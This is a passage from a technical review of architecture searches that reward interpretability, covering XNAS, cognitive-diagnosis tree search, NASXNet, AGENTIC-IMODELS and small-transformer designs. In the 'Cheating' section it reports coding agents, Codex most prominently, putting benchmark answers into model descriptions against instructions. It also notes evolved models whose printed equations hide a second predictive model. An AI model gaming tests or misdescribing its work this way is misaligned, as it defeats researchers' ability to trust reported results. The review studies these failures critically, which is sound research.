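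Using an SAE gives both models features to compare, but each model needs its own SAE, and the SAE's settings affect the score. Suppose one candidate's residual stream is twice as wide as another's. The researcher could give both SAEs the same number of features, or give the wider model's SAE twice as many. AutoInterp and loss recovered generally rise with the number of features, so this choice could determine which candidate scores higher. The type of tool also affects the score. On the same model, Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues got a detection score of 70.2% with an SAE and 80.9% with a transcoder that had an extra linear connection. That gap is larger than many differences between candidates are likely to be.

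Repeating the evaluation with different settings can reduce the influence of any one of them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs at different sparsities for each method under test. Using four sparsities and three seeds would require 12 SAEs for every layer of every candidate, more than most searches would have the compute to train.

Circuit scores have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues point out that circuits built from different kinds of units are hard to compare. Even when the units are the same, counting edges favours designs with sparse weights. If ten nodes feed into ten others in a dense network, nearly all 100 possible connections count, while a sparse network with the same 20 nodes may have only a dozen.

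Ablation can also favor some architectures over others. A neuron in a TopK network is zero most of the time, so setting it to zero puts it in its usual state. A neuron with a smooth activation function may almost never be zero, so setting it to zero can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the circuit. Using average activations instead, as Gao and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

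Researchers can control some of these differences. Comparing models at the same loss, as both Korznikov and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did, prevents a network from looking simple only because it has learned less. Fixing the passages, the language model and the sampling rule in advance removes other differences. If every design in the search space has MLP neurons with an activation function, researchers can score those neurons directly, without an SAE. Output prediction is the most comparable measure, because every candidate with the same vocabulary produces the same kind of output, but it is hard to run thousands of times. A search could use scores that are easier to compute to narrow the candidates, and reserve tests with human readers for the last few.

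| Family | What it rewards | Cost per candidate | Human validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural counts | Few layers, non-zero weights or active neurons; separable groups | Almost nothing | Indirect at best; a low neuron count can go with less readable neurons |
| AutoInterp and related neuron scores | Neurons whose activity a short description predicts | Thousands of language-model requests | Good agreement in related tests on 40 to 56 features; little evidence for small differences between architectures |
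| SAE-based scores | Activations that a few features can rebuild | Training at least one SAE per layer, then up to two hours of tests for each | People have rated the features but not the reconstruction scores |
| Circuit scores | Behaviours that a few parts carry out | A separate pruning run or circuit search for each task or prompt | Researchers have read a small number of circuits by hand |
| Simulatability tests | Outputs that a reader can predict from an explanation | Many human participants, or many language-model requests | Direct with human readers; language-model readers need checking against people |

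## What have searches that reward interpretability found?

A few research groups have used architecture search, or something close to it, to look for models that are easier to understand. Their searches covered image classifiers, networks for genomic data, models of what students know, and regression models for tabular data. Each group defined interpretability in its own way, so the results can't be compared on a common scale. Searches that optimised an interpretability score usually found designs that scored higher, often with little loss of accuracy. There is far less evidence that people would find those designs easier to understand.

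### Image classifiers that keep their classes apart

*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) describes XNAS, an early search that made interpretability an explicit objective. XNAS looked for image classifiers that were both accurate and "introspectable", meaning that images of different classes produce different patterns of activity inside the network.

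XNAS uses NAS-Bench-201, a standard search space. Each network stacks copies of one small cell, and only the cell's design varies. A cell has six connections, and each one applies a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or average pooling, copies its input, or passes nothing on. A convolution applies learned weights to each small patch of an image, while average pooling replaces each patch with its average, without learned weights. There are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 possible cells, but only 6,466 remain after removing equivalent ones.

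The search strategy was NSGA-II, with a population of 64. One objective was accuracy on held-out images, and the other was introspectability:

$$I = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{c<k} D\left(\bar{\Phi}_c, \bar{\Phi}_k\right)$$

*N* is the number of classes. The vector $\bar{\Phi}_c$ contains the average activation of every unit in every layer for images of class *c*. *D* is the cosine distance between two such vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance over all pairs of classes, of which there are 45 in a dataset with ten classes.

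Suppose a network has two neurons and two classes, cats and dogs. Cats activate the neurons at 3 and 1 on average, and dogs at 1 and 3. The cosine of the angle between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.6, so the introspectability is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In a second network, the averages are (4, 3) for cats and (3, 4) for dogs. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the introspectability is 0.04. The first network scores ten times higher because its neurons' responses differ more between the two classes.

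Carmichael and colleagues reasoned that a data scientist or domain expert would find it easier to inspect and debug a network that separates its classes in this way. But the score doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell what a neuron detects. The neuron that responds more strongly to cats might detect pointed ears or living-room carpets, and the introspectability would be 0.4 either way. The score also doesn't measure how the network computes each layer from the previous one, which mechanistic interpretability researchers want to understand.

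For one dataset they weighted each distance by how closely the two class names are related in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They wanted to penalise networks that confuse unrelated things, such as a monkey and a kettle, more than networks that confuse two kinds of monkey, but the printed formula does the reverse. The weight is 1/(1 + the number of steps between the names), so a pair two steps apart gets 1/3 and a pair nine steps apart gets 1/10. Separating two kinds of monkey therefore raises the score more than separating a monkey from a kettle.

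### What XNAS found

Carmichael and colleagues ran the search on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet-16-120 (photographs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, in 120 classes). They compared it with a search that optimised accuracy alone.

| Dataset | Search objective | Highest accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Hypervolume |
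|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy only | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.237 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy only | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.099 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.111 |

The clearest gain was on CIFAR-10, where the highest introspectability rose from 0.328 to 0.552 and the best accuracy stayed about the same. However, the most introspectable network and the most accurate one are usually different networks. The median accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points, but such a drop is less worrying in a two-objective search, which deliberately keeps some inaccurate designs that do well on the other objective. On ImageNet-16-120, the hardest of the three datasets, the highest introspectability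 rose only from 0.301 to 0.317. The figures have no error ranges, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

An accuracy-only search is also an easy baseline to beat. It settles on accurate designs, which in this space tend to have low introspectability (the median on CIFAR-10 was 0.077), so almost any method that searched more widely would cover more of the front. Random sampling would have been a better comparison. If each of the 34 generations on CIFAR-10 added 64 new designs, the search trained about 2,200 designs, or one in seven of those in the space. A random sample of that size would probably contain some designs near each extreme and might come close to the search's hypervolume.

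Along the fronts, designs with more convolutions and fewer pooling layers were more accurate but less introspectable. The more introspectable designs had fewer parameters, trained faster and showed a smaller gap between training and test performance. Introspectability may therefore have been partly a proxy for small size. A search that minimised the number of parameters instead would have taken less computation per candidate and might have found many of the same networks.

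Carmichael and colleagues set the hypervolume reference point at the accuracy of random guessing because some designs had high introspectability but predicted no better than chance. Evidently, a network's inner layers can respond differently to cats and dogs without the network using that difference in its predictions.

The researchers also raised the score through training. Because cosine distance is differentiable, they could add introspectability to the training loss as a second term. Retraining the designs on the CIFAR-10 front this way raised the highest score from 0.552 to 0.654, with a best accuracy of 87.7%. The extra term slowed training by several orders of magnitude, making it too slow for scoring thousands of candidates. A search that uses standard training for every candidate may therefore underrate designs that would score higher with different training.

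### Does introspectability help with debugging?

To test whether the score was useful, Carmichael and colleagues built a measure of confidence from it. They averaged the network's activations over the training images in each class. For a new image, they measured the cosine distance between its activations and the average for the class the network predicted, and treated a short distance as high confidence. In networks with an introspectability above 0.18, this measure tracked accuracy better than the network's output probabilities did.

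They then gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and used the same measure to find them. When they checked the lowest-confidence fifth of the images, the detection rate was about 20% higher for networks with high introspectability than for those with low introspectability.

These results are less independent of the search than they look, because the search maximised the cosine distances between class averages and the tests rely on cosine distances to those same averages. Separating the averages should help a method that measures how far an image is from them.

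Another of their experiments checked the distances between classes against an outside standard, the network's errors. In highly introspectable networks, the distance between two classes predicted how often the network mixed them up, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.59 in networks with low introspectability. In one network the closest pair was classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's usual numbering, and the network did confuse them. But a data scientist could learn this more easily by counting the errors, since computing the class averages requires labelled images anyway. Further training to push the two classes apart helped only somewhat.

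None of these experiments involved human readers. Carmichael and colleagues caution against treating the score as a complete measure of trust or reliability, and point out that someone with access to the model could inflate it.

### Scoring a network against what experts know

An earlier search, described in Zijun Zhang's 2019 thesis on architecture search for biological sequences, used a more specific standard. It optimised networks for accuracy and for how closely their learned weights matched what experts already knew about genomic sequences. When the weighting factor for this prior knowledge was between 0.001 and 1, the networks stayed accurate and became much more interpretable by this measure. Lower values made them less interpretable, and higher values reduced their accuracy.

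A range that covers three orders of magnitude is encouraging because it suggests that researchers don't have to choose the weighting very precisely. Unlike introspectability, the measure refers to something a biologist would recognise. But it is biased against new discoveries, since a network that found a real pattern unknown to experts would score worse than one that confirmed what they believed. It also requires prior knowledge that researchers can compare with a network's weights, and there is little of that for the inner workings of language models.

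### Student models scored by the shape of a formula

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Novel Cognitive Diagnosis Models via Evolutionary Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search*, counted parts instead. A cognitive diagnosis model estimates which concepts a student has mastered from the exercises the student got right and wrong. At its centre is a function that combines information about the student, the exercise and the concepts involved, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Interpretability is important here because teachers act on the diagnosis. The traditional functions are therefore very simple. In item response theory, for example, the predicted chance of a correct answer is

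$$\text{sigmoid}\left(a(\theta - \beta)\right)$$

where θ is the student's ability, β is the difficulty of the exercise, *a* is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A formula like this can be drawn as a tree, with the inputs as leaves and the operations as branching points. Yang and colleagues searched over such trees using 15 operations, including addition, multiplication, the sigmoid and small trainable layers. They ran a version of NSGA-II for 100 generations with a population of 100, and derived half of the first generation from four existing models. One objective was predictive performance. The other was an interpretability score:

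$$f = \left(1 - \frac{d-1}{10}\right) + \frac{b}{200} + \left(0.001 - \frac{n}{20000}\right)$$

*d* is the depth of the tree, *b* is its breadth (the number of leaves) and *n* is the number of operations. The constants make depth matter most. Between trees of equal depth, the broader one ranks higher, and the number of operations matters only when breadth is also equal.

A tree of depth 2 with two leaves and three operations scores 0.9 + 0.01 + 0.00085 = 0.91085. A tree of depth 3 with one leaf and three operations scores 0.80585. Adding three leaves and one operation to the second tree without making it deeper raises its score to 0.82080, so a formula with four inputs counts as more interpretable than one of the same depth with a single input. Yang and colleagues argue that extra inputs make a prediction easier to explain and that depth makes a model hard to follow. Both claims are plausible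 for small trees, but the researchers based this ordering on earlier research and their own judgement of example trees, and a teacher given four inputs might well disagree.

The search found a wide range of compromises. On ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring service, the shallowest selected design reached an AUC of 0.762. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best existing model, RCD, reached 0.773, and the deepest selected design beat RCD by more than 0.07. Yang and colleagues' significance test on this dataset, which pooled results from several ways of splitting the data, found no significant difference between the new designs and either RCD or KSCD, the two strongest competitors, although they describe nearly all of their designs as significantly better than every existing model.

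The interpretability score also ignores one part of the model, a neural network with layers of 512, 256 and 1 units. This network turns a tree's output into a prediction when the output is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The shallower designs had the best interpretability scores, yet all of them used this network. The deeper, more accurate designs tended not to. Yang and colleagues constrained the network so that greater proficiency never lowers the predicted chance of success, and they consider the result as interpretable as a design without the network. A teacher would know the direction of each effect but would have no practical way to work out its size.

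### Searching around a component that explains itself

A search can also build interpretability into every candidate instead of making it an objective. *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (Li and King, 2023) takes this approach with a system called NASXNet. It starts from ProtoPNet, a hand-designed image classifier with a prototype layer. This layer compares patches of a new image with patches from training images, called prototypes, and the network classifies the image by which prototypes it resembles. A user can see, for example, that the network identified a sparrow because its head and wing looked like those in particular training photographs.

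Adding a prototype layer usually lowers accuracy. Li and King suspected this was because the rest of the network, which extracts features from the image, had been designed for a different purpose. They used a variant of DARTS to search for a better feature extractor, judging it by classification loss with the prototype layer in place. They left the prototypes out for the first five of 50 epochs, trained a conventional classifier alongside them for the next 40, and relied on prototypes alone for the last five. When they skipped the first two stages, training didn't converge.

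On photographs of birds, NASXNet reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the best ProtoPNet and 83.3% for EfficientNet-B6, a conventional network. On cars, the figures were 91.2%, 89.0% and 93.1%. NASXNet also had fewer parameters than either, at 30 million. Li and King call its performance "on par with non-explainable models", which is fair for the bird results. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, NASXNet reached only 75.1%, compared with 87.2% for EfficientNet-B6. The best ProtoPNet reached 74.9%, which is within the margin of error of NASXNet's result, so on this dataset the search closed almost none of the gap between ProtoPNet and EfficientNet-B6.

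The search never measured interpretability. One term in the training loss pushes prototypes apart, which reduces duplicates and probably makes the explanations more informative, but the evidence for this is a handful of example images. Li and King also acknowledge that the feature extractor remains hard to understand. A user can see that the network considers two patches similar and still have no idea why. (They describe their work as the first use of architecture search to develop explainable deep learning models, though both XNAS and Zhang's thesis came earlier.)

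Even so, this may be a more practical use of search than optimising an unreliable score. If researchers already have a component that people can read, they can keep it fixed and search only for a design of the rest of the network that works well with it. The claim that the result is interpretable then depends on evidence about that one component.

### Asking a language model about the printed model

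*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to invent new regression models for tables of data. The agent edits a Python file that defines how the regression model fits data, makes predictions, and prints a description of itself. After each edit, the agent receives one score for prediction and one for interpretability, and uses them to decide what to try next. The search space is effectively any program the agent can write, rather than a fixed set of network designs.

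Singh and colleagues wanted models that other AI agents could interpret when analysing data, so they used a language model as the reader. Their agent interpretability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly after seeing only the model's printed description. Each test has four steps:

1. Generate artificial data from a known formula.
2. Fit the model to the data and have it print its description.
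3. Give GPT-4o the description and a question with a definite answer.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for rounding.

Suppose the data come from *y* = 3*x*<sub>0</sub> + 2*x*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, with a third variable that has no effect. A linear model fitted to these data might be printed as *y* = 2.98*x*<sub>0</sub> + 1.97*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.03*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01. If GPT-4o is asked what the model predicts when *x*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and the other variables are 0, it should answer 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. This test is close to Lipton's simulatability, except that a language model works out the prediction instead of a person.

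The 200 tests cover making a prediction, identifying the most important variable, working out how the output changes when an input changes, and finding an input that would produce a given output. The agents could see 43 of the tests during the search, and Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 for the final evaluation. Across all models, GPT-4o identified the most important variable 97% of the time but found the input for a target output only 25% of the time. It could fail at finding the input even when the printed equation contained all the information it needed.

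They measured how well each model predicted by ranking all the models on each of 65 datasets and averaging the ranks, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. Nine runs with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 467 working models, which they compared with 16 existing methods.

| Model | Prediction rank (lower is better) | Interpretability score | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 | Existing pretrained neural network |
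| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Evolved; prints a linear equation but adds a hidden correction |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Evolved; prints an equation trained to imitate a more complex model |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | Evolved; adds up a separate effect for each variable |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | Evolved; a decision tree with four leaves |
| Ordinary least squares | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 | Existing linear regression |

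Before the search, a user had to choose between good predictions and a readable description. TabPFN predicted best but scored 0.17 for interpretability, while ordinary least squares (OLS) scored 0.69 but predicted poorly. HingeEBM seems to offer both, predicting almost as well as TabPFN and scoring slightly higher than OLS, but the comparison looks less favourable given how HingeEBM works.

### A description that leaves out half the model

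HingeEBM first fits a sum of lines, one for each variable, each of which can bend at two points. If that leaves enough of the variation unexplained, it fits a second, more flexible model to the errors and adds the two predictions. The printed description omits the second model and replaces each bent line in the first with a single slope.

Singh and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which the true effect of *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1.5*x*<sub>2</sub> above zero and only 0.3*x*<sub>2</sub> below it. HingeEBM printed

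$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

under a heading that calls it a ridge regression, a standard kind of linear model. At *x*<sub>2</sub> = −2, with the other variables at 0, this equation gives about −3.19. The true value is −0.6, and the full model, whose hidden part captures the change in slope, would presumably predict something close to that. A reader who trusted the equation would be badly wrong about the model in that region.

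Several other successful models work in a similar way. Of the ten that Singh and colleagues selected for their final library, HybridGAM predicts with a hidden random forest in addition to the model it prints. Two more use complex models to predict batches of data but print a simpler equation. This trick emerged independently in different runs of the search, which makes sense because a complex hidden model improves the prediction rank and a simple printed one improves the interpretability score.

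A simplified description can be useful, and the tests penalise one that is too inaccurate, because some questions are about what the fitted model would predict. But other questions are about the formula behind the data, and these can be answered correctly from a description that doesn't describe the model. A score of 0.71 for HingeEBM therefore means something different from 0.71 for the four-leaf tree, which has no hidden second model.

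### Cheating, and a stricter reader

Some of the evolved models' printed descriptions contained answers to the 43 development questions, even though the prompt had told the agents not to include them. These models scored well on the questions the agents could see and much worse on the held-out ones. Codex at its highest effort setting produced the most prominent cases. After Singh and colleagues excluded models with suspiciously large drops, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.65 across the remaining 228 data points. That is reasonable agreement, but excluding the models with the largest drops was bound to raise the correlation.

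The choice of reader also affected the scores. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, the two sets of scores for 41 models correlated at 0.83, but many models scored lower. HingeEBM fell to 0.50 and TabPFN to about zero. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right, which raised some of the original scores.

Singh and colleagues also ran a search with GPT-5.4 as the reader from the start. The best designs scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.69 for OLS. This search favoured plainer models, including several variants of linear regression. It was a single run, and repeated runs with the same agent and settings varied a lot, so the shift may not be due to the stricter reader. But one would expect such a shift if the more elaborate designs had benefited from GPT-4o's tendency to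 guess.

### Did the evolved models help anyone?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether their evolved models help AI agents analyse data. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by human experts. Four agents analysed the data with standard statistical tools, then again with the ten evolved models added. GPT-4o graded each analysis against the reference for correctness, completeness and clarity, from 1 to 10.

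| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The gains were large for the weaker agents and small for the strongest. Drawing attention to a package does not explain them by itself: when the prompt recommended either of two existing packages of interpretable models, the Copilot scores changed by less than 4%. One apparent reason for the improvement is that HingeEBM prints a coefficient for every variable. In a dataset on mortgage lending, this helped agents notice a small effect of gender that they had otherwise missed or understated. (The text of the paper claims an improvement on all 13 datasets for every agent, but in its detailed results Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 slipped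 from 7.9 to 7.7 on one of them, which is within the margin of error.)

This is better evidence than a higher interpretability score, because the agents had to use the models to answer real questions. However, they received all ten models at once, so the result doesn't show that models with higher interpretability scores help more. Part of the gain could also come from the instructions they received for using the models, or from the models' better predictions. A language model did the grading, though it had expert analyses to compare against.

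The study used no human readers. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans, and leave that to future studies. Language models and people could easily differ in what they can read. A language model has no trouble reading a table with 30 thresholds that would exhaust a person, while a person might understand at a glance a graph that a language model cannot read from text.

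### No published search over transformers

As of October 2026, no published search over transformer designs appears to include an interpretability objective. Searches such as Jiang and colleagues' LLMForge optimise loss, size and hardware efficiency, and the language-model agents that now propose transformer designs also optimise for performance.

The scores from the existing searches would not transfer easily to language models. Introspectability needs a set of classes, and each possible next token could be treated as one. For a model that reads single characters, the calculation would be manageable, since 100 characters make 4,950 pairs of classes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would make about 1.25 billion pairs, many of them involving tokens too rare to give a reliable average. With either vocabulary, the score would only show that the model's activity differs depending on what comes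 next, which is true to some degree of any model that predicts well.

Tree depth roughly corresponds to the number of layers, but each transformer layer contains far more than one operation, and its neurons have no given meaning comparable to a student's ability or an exercise's difficulty. The agent interpretability score is the hardest to adapt because it needs a printed description short enough to read, and a table of several hundred thousand weights would be too long. Someone would have to write a summary of each trained network, and the search could then raise its score by improving the summaries, much as it did with HingeEBM.

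The closest evidence for transformers comes from researchers who designed an architecture by hand, or varied one or two settings over a small grid, and then measured how interpretable the trained models were.

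## Do design choices change how interpretable a small transformer is?

An interpretability objective can steer a search only if some designs in the search space are more interpretable than others. Testing this requires training several designs and comparing them at the same prediction error, which few researchers have done. In the best comparison, limiting how many MLP neurons can be active at once made a large difference to interpretability. For most other design choices, the evidence comes from models of unequal quality or from selected examples.

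### One grid of 35 models

Korznikov and colleagues trained their models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model has five layers, eight attention heads and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. Only the MLP differs:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}} x))$$

The researchers varied two settings, *M* and *K*. The width multiplier *M* gives each layer 256*M* neurons, and they used seven values from 1 to 64, each double the last. *K* is the number of neurons that stay active for each token. They set it to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or left out the TopK step, which gives an ordinary dense model. The combinations make 35 models.

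They report AutoInterp scores for four of them:

| Model | *M* | *K* | MLP neurons per layer | AutoInterp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 1 | No limit | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 4 | No limit | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 32 | No limit | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 32 | 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

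The sparse model scored 0.26 higher than the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement, but they measure it from zero, and guessing already scores 0.5. The sparse model's margin above 0.5 is about three and a half times the dense model's.

The sparse model is also eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss, so width could explain part of the gap. The third dense model has as many neurons and weights as the sparse model and lacks only the TopK step. It scored 0.667. By this comparison, sparsity accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.26 gap and width for the other 0.06, which is small enough to be noise.

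Part of the 0.20 difference may arise because TopK sets many weak activations to zero before they are sampled for the test. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions predict weak activations less accurately than strong ones. The gain is partly real, since an activation that never reaches the rest of the network needs no explanation. But a test that used only strong activations might find a smaller difference between the two models.

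### What the grid leaves open

Korznikov and colleagues chose their main model because it was the sparsest one with few dead neurons, not for its interpretability. They count a neuron as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million. At *M* = 64 and *K* = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, even though training regularly reset neurons that almost never fired. At *M* = 32 the share was 3.5%, so they chose that model.

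This way of choosing avoids the bias of picking a model for a lucky score, but it leaves a single sparse model to represent the 28 in the grid. The paper's appendices add more circuits and detailed profiles of 20 neurons, but no further AutoInterp scores. The score might rise steadily as *K* falls from 64 to 8, or *K* = 64 might already give most of the benefit. In the first case, a search would have a trade-off to explore. In the second, choosing a design would be close to a yes-or-no decision about whether to use TopK at all.

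All 35 models also share one random seed and one data order, so the intervals in the table can't include variation between training runs. A gap of 0.26 would probably remain with a new seed, but the gap of 0.04 between the two narrower dense models might not.

The missing scores would be fairly easy to get, because all 35 models are public. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* used roughly 11 language-model requests per neuron. At that rate, testing 100 neurons in each of the other 31 models would take about 34,000 requests, or 11 hours if sent one after another. Training new seeds would take much more compute.

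### How width and sparsity trade off

The researchers did measure the validation loss of every model in the grid, and they fitted a formula to it:

$$L(M, K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

According to this formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by about 1%. The two effects are nearly independent, so reducing *K* raises the loss by about the same proportion at any width.

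A designer can therefore make up for a smaller *K* with a larger *M*. If *K* shrinks by a factor *r*, *M* must grow by a factor of *r* to the power 0.015/0.038, or about 0.4, to keep the loss constant. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires an MLP about 8<sup>0.4</sup>, or 2.3, times as wide. The exponents are uncertain, and the extremes of their 95% intervals put this factor between 1.9 and 3.0. The increase is larger when the starting model has no limit on active neurons. The sparse model needed *M* = 32 to match the loss of the dense model with *M* = 4.

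The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss across the grid, but it isn't precise enough to replace measurement. For the main sparse model, it predicts a loss of 1.441, and the measured loss was 1.466. That 1.7% error is about half of the 3.2% increase the formula predicts for going from 64 active neurons to 8. A search could use such a formula to decide which widths to try for a given *K*, but it would still need to measure the loss before treating two models as loss-matched.

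### Circuits and compression

The sparse model's circuits are small, with a median of 12 neurons, but Korznikov and colleagues extracted none from the dense models, so it is unclear whether TopK made the circuits smaller. Predictions about children's stories may be easy to reproduce with few neurons. The sparse circuits also vary in quality. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 reached a faithfulness of 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the target word's probability by at least 80% in only 11.

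Another of their experiments suggests why narrow dense models score badly. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse model's middle layer, which has 8,192, and measured which sparse neurons tended to be active together with each dense neuron. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One of them combined body parts, verbs that follow "they", the word "again" after "together", and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing. The dense MLP was copying a sparse layer, however, so a dense model trained directly on text might learn different features.

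### Splitting the residual stream

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, changed the residual stream instead of the MLP. In a standard transformer, the stream soon mixes information about the token itself with information about its context. Their Late Fusion Architecture keeps two vectors for each position:

$$X_T^{(\ell)} = X_T^{(0)}, \qquad X_E^{(\ell)} = X_E^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn} + \text{MLP}$$

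The token stream $X_T$ holds the original token embedding and stays the same in every layer. Attention and the MLP can read both streams, but they write only to the context stream $X_E$. The model combines the two streams at the end to predict the next token. The design also keeps each attention head's channels separate.

Kerce and Fox trained four models on TinyStories, each with six layers and six heads per layer, adding one restriction at a time:

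| Model | Token stream | Attention heads | MLP | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not separate | Mixed | Ordinary | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Frozen stream only | Frozen | Mixed | Ordinary | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| Late Fusion | Frozen | Separate | Ordinary | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| Fully separated | Frozen | Separate | Separate channels | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

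This is a sensible way to find out which restriction matters, but the models differ in both loss and size. Late Fusion's loss is 5.2% higher than the standard model's, so any difference between them may partly reflect how much each has learned.

Kerce and Fox tested the models on pronouns. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", "it" should refer to the key, even if the key and the box swap places. They measured how much each head's attention to the right noun changes with the order. In the last layer, the most order-sensitive head scored 0.276 in the Late Fusion model and 0.058 in the standard one. They take this as evidence that information about position stays separately visible in Late Fusion. But the standard model also has order-sensitive heads in earlier layers, where the highest score is 0.19. A high score also doesn't show that anyone can explain what the head does.

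The best head in each model gave the right noun the most attention about equally often, in 48.3% of cases for Late Fusion and 46.9% for the standard model. Late Fusion had 12 heads above 30%, compared with 7 in the standard model, and its best five were close together in the middle layers, which could save a researcher some searching. Kerce and Fox also report that these five did much better than the heads in the same positions in the standard model, but that comparison is uninformative because the two models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect heads in the same position to have the same function.

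They then switched off the order-sensitive heads to see whether the models could still tell tools from containers. A design that separates position from meaning should lose little of this ability. The abstract reports an effect size of −0.158 for Late Fusion and −0.672 for "entangled baselines", but the second figure is for the fully separated model, which also has a frozen stream. The standard transformer's effect size was −0.298, so Late Fusion's advantage over it is about twofold, rather than the fourfold the abstract's figures suggest.

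Even that may be generous. Late Fusion's preference for the tool, measured as the extra attention it gets, fell 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. In the fully separated model it fell 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. Late Fusion's absolute drop was smaller because its preference was small to begin with. The seven heads that Kerce and Fox switched off as trackers of position also include the model's best head for finding the right noun, which scores 0.23 on order sensitivity. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the claim that separate heads handle position and meaning.

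One result favours the architecture more clearly. The share of heads that preferred the same noun in both orders averaged 42% for Late Fusion, 19% for the standard model and 11% for the fully separated one. These averages come from three noun pairs, and the models' losses still differ, so they are a reason to run a larger test. The low figure for the fully separated model also suggests that adding more restrictions can reduce this consistency.

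*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a related design with 29 million parameters and an adjustable degree of mixing between heads. Compared with the dense version, fully independent heads raised the validation loss by 8%, while a limited form of mixing raised it by 2.5%. A search could easily vary this setting. Kerce and Fox ask whether transparency measures could guide an automated architecture search, but their current measures would need many more test sentences first.

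### MLPs that linear algebra can take apart

Some design choices may make a network easier to analyse without making its neurons easier to describe. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied an MLP with no activation function. It multiplies the input by two different matrices and then multiplies the results together, entry by entry:

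$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Because the layer only multiplies pairs of inputs, any direction in its output can be written as $x^T Q x$, where the matrix *Q* comes directly from the weights. A standard method from linear algebra then splits *Q* into independent parts:

$$x^T Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^T x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is an eigenvector, a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the strength and sign of its effect. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can describe the output with a few patterns and find them without a dataset. An ordinary MLP has no such exact breakdown because the activation function it applies to each neuron doesn't reduce to products of inputs.

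Suppose an output should be high only when a sentence contains both a negation, $x_1$, and a negative word, $x_2$. The product $x_1 x_2$ does this, and it splits into two patterns:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

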